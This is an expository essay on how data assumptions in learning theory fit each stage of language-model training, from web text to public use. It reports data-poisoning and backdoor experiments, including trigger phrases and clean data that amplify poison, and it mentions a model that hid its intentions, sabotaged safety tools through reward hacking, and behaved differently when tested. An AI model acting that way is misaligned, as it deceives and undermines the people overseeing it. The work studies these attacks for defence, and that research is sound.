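No single assumption about data fits every stage of a language model's training and use, because different people and programs choose the examples at each stage. Developers first collect text from the web, filter it and train the model to predict it. They then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers, ask people which of its answers they prefer, and use reinforcement learning to reward the better ones. Finally, the public uses the model.

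### Web text: random order, chosen content

Millions of people write web pages for their own reasons, and developers decide which pages to collect. Developers usually shuffle the documents before training, but Mehrotra and colleagues note in their work on contaminated data that developers often put easier material before harder material.

Shuffling makes every order of the documents equally likely, so an adversary can no longer control when the model sees each document. It doesn't change which documents are in the corpus. If 3% of the pages about a medicine give the wrong dose, about 3% of those in any large part of the shuffled corpus will also be wrong, and a second pass through the data won't correct them. Training on a shuffled corpus therefore resembles drawing documents at random from that corpus, which may be very different from the text developers want the model to learn from.

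Shuffling the data doesn't remove Gold's obstacle to identification either. Someone who controls the content of the data can make an informative string rare instead of placing it late in the sequence, and Angluin's result for arbitrary distributions shows that this is enough to keep a learner from identifying the language.

People also copy text from one web page to another. If 1,000 pages repeat one person's false claim, a learner that treats the pages as independent evidence will be far too confident in that claim.

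### Missing and wrong examples

Gold's adversary has to list every member of the target language and nothing else, whereas web text leaves a lot out and contains many errors. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* that, for every countable list of candidate languages, a learner can still generate in the limit when the adversary shows only an infinite part of the target language.

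In one of their examples, candidate Lₙ contains every natural number except n. Suppose the target is L₇ and the adversary lists only even numbers. The learner can't tell from these which odd number is missing. The only candidate that lies inside L₇ is L₇ itself, so the learner cannot reliably name a candidate whose members are all valid. But it can still generate valid numbers by outputting an unseen number larger than t in round t. Every output from round 7 onwards is valid, although the learner never finds out that 7 is missing.

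Omissions reduce how much of the target a learner can cover. If the adversary shows at least a fraction α of the target, measured along a fixed ordering of its members, Kleinberg and Wei's learner eventually produces at least α/2 of it. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary can list about half the strings before the learner gets to them.

*Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) lets the adversary insert finitely many wrong strings. Generation is still possible for every countable list of candidates, and Mehrotra and colleagues give a short proof. For each candidate, they add to the list every set made from it by inserting or removing finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, and one of its sets matches the adversary's examples exactly. Once all the wrong strings have appeared, any unseen member of that set must belong to the target.

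The learner may need more examples when the data contains wrong strings, but the number can be bounded for some simple classes of languages. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) studied finite lists of regular languages and of two simpler types. If their bound is B examples for data without errors, it rises to B + kN for data with k wrong strings and a list of N candidate languages. With 250 wrong strings and 100 candidates, the bound rises by 25,000 examples.

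Uncountable collections can be much more fragile. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, constructed one that a learner can generate from in the limit, but not if the adversary omits a single string or inserts a single wrong one. Further errors don't always matter, however. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, showed that if the number of examples needed must not depend on their order, any collection that allows generation despite one wrong string also allows it despite any fixed finite number of them.

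Mehrotra and colleagues go further and allow infinitely many wrong strings, along with arbitrary omissions. They prove that generation remains possible for every countable list of candidates only if the share of wrong strings among the first n examples tends to zero. Their learner ranks the candidates and moves one down whenever too many examples lie outside it. The target moves down only finitely often, while unsuitable candidates keep moving down. The learner outputs a string shared by the top candidates.

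A small example shows why a constant share of errors is worse. Suppose there are ten candidates, one for each digit d, and candidate d contains the positive integers that don't end in d. Whichever candidate is the target, the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. This list contains the whole target, and about 10% of its examples are wrong. Every number ends in some digit, so at least one digit must end infinitely many of the learner's outputs. The learner fails if the target is the candidate that excludes numbers ending in that digit. The same argument works for an error share of about 1% with 100 candidates, one for each possible pair of last two digits.

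Random order wouldn't help here, because i.i.d. examples in which every last digit is equally likely look the same for all ten targets. Labels that marked the wrong examples would solve the problem. So would a limit on the distribution, such as a guarantee that the invalid ending is rarer than each valid one.

Nothing suggests that the share of errors in web text tends to zero as developers collect more of it, so this theorem gives no guarantee for web text. Mehrotra and colleagues also proved that infinitely many errors, however sparse, can prevent a learner from covering any positive fraction of the target. They showed that coverage becomes possible again if the adversary can't show hard examples too early. Their rule orders the target's members from easy to hard and requires the n-th example, if valid, to be among the first Mn members. If the share of errors also tends to zero, the strings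 that the learner can produce eventually make up nearly 1/M of the target, or about half for M = 2. By contrast, assuming only that examples are drawn independently did not make full coverage any easier.

### Data that match no hypothesis

The results so far assume that the target is on the learner's list of candidates. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops this assumption. Its examples are i.i.d. draws from any distribution, and the learner tries to name the candidate least likely to miss a fresh draw.

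If some candidate achieves the lowest possible chance of a miss, the learner's expected excess over this minimum can fall almost exponentially as the number of draws grows. But there may be no best candidate. For example, if the candidates are the sets {1, …, n} and the data cover all the positive integers, a larger set always has a lower chance of a miss. For some collections without a best candidate, the excess can fall arbitrarily slowly.

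This standard does not penalize choosing too large a set. If one candidate contains every string, a learner can choose it without looking at the data, and that set will contain every string drawn. Such a learner would be no use for alignment, because it has not learned to exclude anything.

Generation is harder without a link between the data and the list. For every learner, there is a distribution on which it fails at least 99% of the time at infinitely many sample sizes. With a finite list, however, the failure rate can fall exponentially if D covers the whole of some candidate, even when D also produces many strings outside it.

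This is probably the closest of these models to a shuffled web corpus. Under its definition of success, however, a new string is valid if D could have produced it, so a learner trained on a mixture of helpful and harmful text could succeed by producing harmful text.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Some people who publish on the web may want to corrupt a model, and they can give it a backdoor by planting poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of documents needed depends on the size of the model and its training data.

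The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models in this half were trained on far more clean text. The other half, all at the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that ratio. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

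In a second experiment, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. For the same number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well at every share they tested. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

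Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, more than 600 times as many as the attack needed. Assuming even a small fixed share can therefore greatly overstate how many documents an attacker must supply.

These attacks taught simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those behaviours would survive later stages of training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German.

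The result is consistent with the theorems, in which generation tolerates any finite number of wrong strings. Those theorems require only that the learner eventually produce valid strings, not that it respond correctly to every prompt. A poisoned model can write normally until the trigger appears. A guarantee about average error wouldn't rule out the problem either. If a model reproduced the poisoned behaviour only on text like the poisoned documents, this would affect 0.00016% of the tokens in a corpus like its training data.

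### Filtering exchanges errors for omissions

Before training, developers remove text they consider false, harmful or low-quality. Suppose 5% of documents are bad, and a filter removes 90% of these and 10% of the good ones. Bad documents then make up about 0.6% of what is left. Collecting more text won't reduce this share unless the filter also gets better.

Filtering out errors is usually worthwhile for generation alone, even if it also removes some valid strings, because a learner can tolerate far more omissions than errors. In safe generation, however, the learner must also avoid harmful strings and may need labelled examples of them, which are lost if the filter deletes those strings.

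The filter's mistakes may also be correlated. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing each of 250 poisoned documents, about 25 would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to poison Souly and colleagues' models. But an attacker's documents are likely to resemble one another, so a filter that misses one may miss them all. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) found in a stress test that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

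Text written by another model can carry information that no reader would notice. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The same process can transmit misalignment through data that appear benign, but only if the teacher and student share a base model. A filter based on the meaning of the text would not detect a problem in such data.

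### Demonstrations and diluted poison

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers written by people or other models. Developers choose the tasks and can check many of the answers, so the examples come closer to i.i.d. draws from a distribution the developers want. However, Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could be among them.

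Developers can shuffle the data within a stage, but the stages come in a fixed order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that tendencies learned from web text may be hard to overwrite, and cites evidence that models resist later training and revert to those tendencies. A theorem that treats all the training data as one shuffled sample does not account for the effect of stage order.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean demonstrations can strengthen the effect of bad ones instead of diluting it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

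The copy never answered in German when trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists did not have this effect. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the copy answered in German at most 4% of the time.

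They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so either could account for the German teacher's influence. Training on these examples tends to tie the influence to the task, which is more prominent than the name and doesn't appear in ordinary questions. The clean examples show the same task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. They work much like labelled non-members in Gold's model, which help a learner reject the wrong hypothesis, except that here they help the model learn something its developers don't want.

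Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training keeps the student close to the original model. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

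The formula fits the overall pattern but doesn't explain every result. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones mixed in.

The effect also appeared in tasks that did not involve hidden signals from a teacher:

- After fine-tuning on 600 answers with outdated bird names, two small models sounded as though they were living in the 19th century in at most 10% of responses to Michael. With 20,000 modern bird names as well, Qwen3-8B did so 71.9% of the time.
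- A digit classifier saw 500 images with a white patch and the wrong label. Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits raised its error rate on patched images of other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.
- In a test of misalignment, the poisoned examples showed a model exploiting flaws in how a task was graded, under a prompt that asked it to do so. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When they made up only 20% of the data, the figure was 15.7%.

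Apart from the digit classifier, these experiments used two small language models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test the effect in pretraining.

### What a fraction leaves out

Many theorems assume that at most some fraction of the data is bad, and their guarantees improve as that fraction shrinks. In the German experiment, the attack failed when poisoned lists made up 100% of the data and succeeded when they made up under 5%, so ranking the two data sets by that fraction would have identified the wrong one as more dangerous.

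The number of poisoned examples isn't enough either, since it was 5,000 in both cases. Clean data made little difference to the attacks by Souly and colleagues and strengthened those by Clarke and colleagues. In other work that Clarke and colleagues cite, clean data weakened the poison. The student hardly picked up the trait when 25% of the examples came from a teacher without it.

A more realistic assumption would specify how many bad examples there are, whether they share a feature that the clean data lack, and how closely the clean data resemble them. It would also have to apply to the whole training set, because a developer who tested the 5,000 lists by training a model on them alone would have found nothing wrong.

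The fraction of bad data still helps bound a model's average error. It also matters for ordinary mistakes, as in the last-digits example, where a constant share of errors prevents any learner from succeeding. But a small fraction doesn't limit what the model does when it encounters a rare trigger.

### Preference data

In preference training, developers or users choose the prompts, the current model generates the answers, and raters label them. Batches collected at different times may therefore come from different distributions. Answers that the model rarely gives will also be missing from the data, which is known as the coverage problem.

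Comparisons may not be independent even within one batch. Suppose 50 raters make 100,000 comparisons, and half of the raters prefer confident answers to correct ones. More comparisons from the same raters would measure this preference more precisely but would not correct it.

Raters can also be hostile. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which attackers had to poison about 5% of the preference data to create a backdoor that worked on any prompt. Souly and colleagues point out that such studies did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so we can't tell whether the attack needed a certain share or a certain number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the share matters more at this stage, though it appears to.

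### Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its own training data. In round t, it receives a prompt xₜ and samples an answer yₜ from its current policy πₜ. A reward model, a test or a person scores the answer, and training uses the score to produce the next policy, πₜ₊₁.

The model's answers at this stage are not i.i.d., because their distribution changes after every update and depends on earlier answers. Answers within one batch may be independent draws from the same policy, but the next batch comes from an updated policy, and a random error in the first batch can change what appears in the second.

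A model's own answers don't fit adversarial enumeration either, because they may be bad and some good answers may never appear. But the model gets a score for each answer, which a learner in Gold's setting never does.

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer with probability one in a million and draws 10,000 answers per round. The expected number of times this answer appears in the first round is 0.01. If the policy never changed, the answer would eventually appear with probability 1. But suppose each update halves its probability for as long as it hasn't appeared, because other answers earn rewards. The expected number of appearances before any reward could reverse the decline is then at most

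0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02,

so there is at least a 98% chance that the model never gives the answer, however long training lasts.

Training exploits errors in the reward much as an outside attacker would, because it makes the answers that benefit from those errors more common. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper in which researchers trained a model on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

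A suitable data model would therefore let the learner choose its own examples and receive imperfect scores for them. A guarantee would require a bound on the scoring errors for later policies' answers, and some reason to expect the learner to produce any good answers.

### Training on earlier outputs

A slower form of feedback occurs when a model's outputs reach the web and developers train later models on them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality model collapse. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) adds this feedback to generation in the limit. In each round, the adversary shows the learner either a member of the target language or something the learner produced earlier, without indicating which.

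Some learners can cope with this easily. Suppose that d different valid examples guarantee success, whatever the target. The learner can repeat its first example until it has seen d different strings. All d strings are valid, because the adversary has had nothing misleading to replay. The learner's later outputs are valid too, so replaying them does no harm. Racca and colleagues proved that whenever such a d exists, replay doesn't increase the number of examples needed.

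Generation in the limit also remains possible for every countable list, but it fails for some uncountable collections that would allow it without replay. Replay limits the learner more if it has to name a candidate that lies inside the target. The adversary may then show any member of any candidate the learner has named. This is like publishing a whole model, which anyone can use to produce text.

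Three candidates are enough to make this task impossible. Suppose there are infinitely many red, green and blue strings and one white string, and each candidate contains the white string and all the strings of two of the other colours. The adversary shows the white string, and the learner has to name a candidate, say the one with red and green. The adversary then shows a blue string, which must be genuine because that candidate has no blue strings. The target therefore contains blue and either red or green. The adversary can then show every string of every colour, since any red or green one might be a replay. The examples are the same for both possible targets, and neither target contains the other, so the learner cannot settle on a safe answer.

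Without replay, the learner would solve this problem as soon as it had seen two colours. A reliable mark on generated text would also let the learner solve it, provided every genuine string appeared unmarked at least once. Such a mark is a kind of label, and it helps even though the adversary still controls the order of the strings.

The number and kind of replayed errors depend on what the learner has produced, unlike those of ordinary contamination, so a developer can't estimate them once from an old corpus and assume they will stay the same.

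### Use by the public

Once a model is available, its users choose the inputs. Each message in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, and many people may ask about the same event on the same day, including events that happened after the training data was collected. A smoothed-data assumption may still describe ordinary users' inputs reasonably well, but attacks require a worst-case assumption.

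A deployed model needs more than one guarantee, because an overall failure rate doesn't show which requests fail. If 999,000 of a million requests are ordinary and 1,000 come from attackers, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean that about one ordinary request in 1,000 fails or that every attack succeeds. Testing the model on past requests may not distinguish these cases, particularly if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

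The table gives the best-fitting data model for each stage.

| Stage | Who chooses the examples | Order and independence | What may be missing | Who might be hostile | Best-fitting data model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Writers, and developers who collect pages | Mostly shuffled; pages copy one another | Unwritten, private or uncollected material | People who plant documents | Random draws from a contaminated, incomplete corpus that may match no hypothesis |
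| Filtering | Developers and their classifiers | Order matters little; mistakes are related | Good text removed by mistake, and examples of harm | People who know how the filter works | Partial enumeration with some remaining errors |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Developers, contractors and other models | Shuffled within the stage, but after web text | Unusual tasks and situations | Contractors | i.i.d. labelled data with a small number of adversarial examples |
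| Preference data | Developers or users, the current model and raters | Batches depend on the model; raters repeat their biases | Answers the model rarely gives | Raters | i.i.d. comparisons within a batch, with related errors |
| Reinforcement learning | The current model, given prompts from developers | Each update changes later examples | Answers the model has stopped trying | Possibly the model itself | Data chosen by the learner, with imperfect scores |
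| Public use | Users | Messages depend on earlier ones | Future events and new uses | Attackers | Smoothed data for ordinary users, worst-case inputs for attackers |
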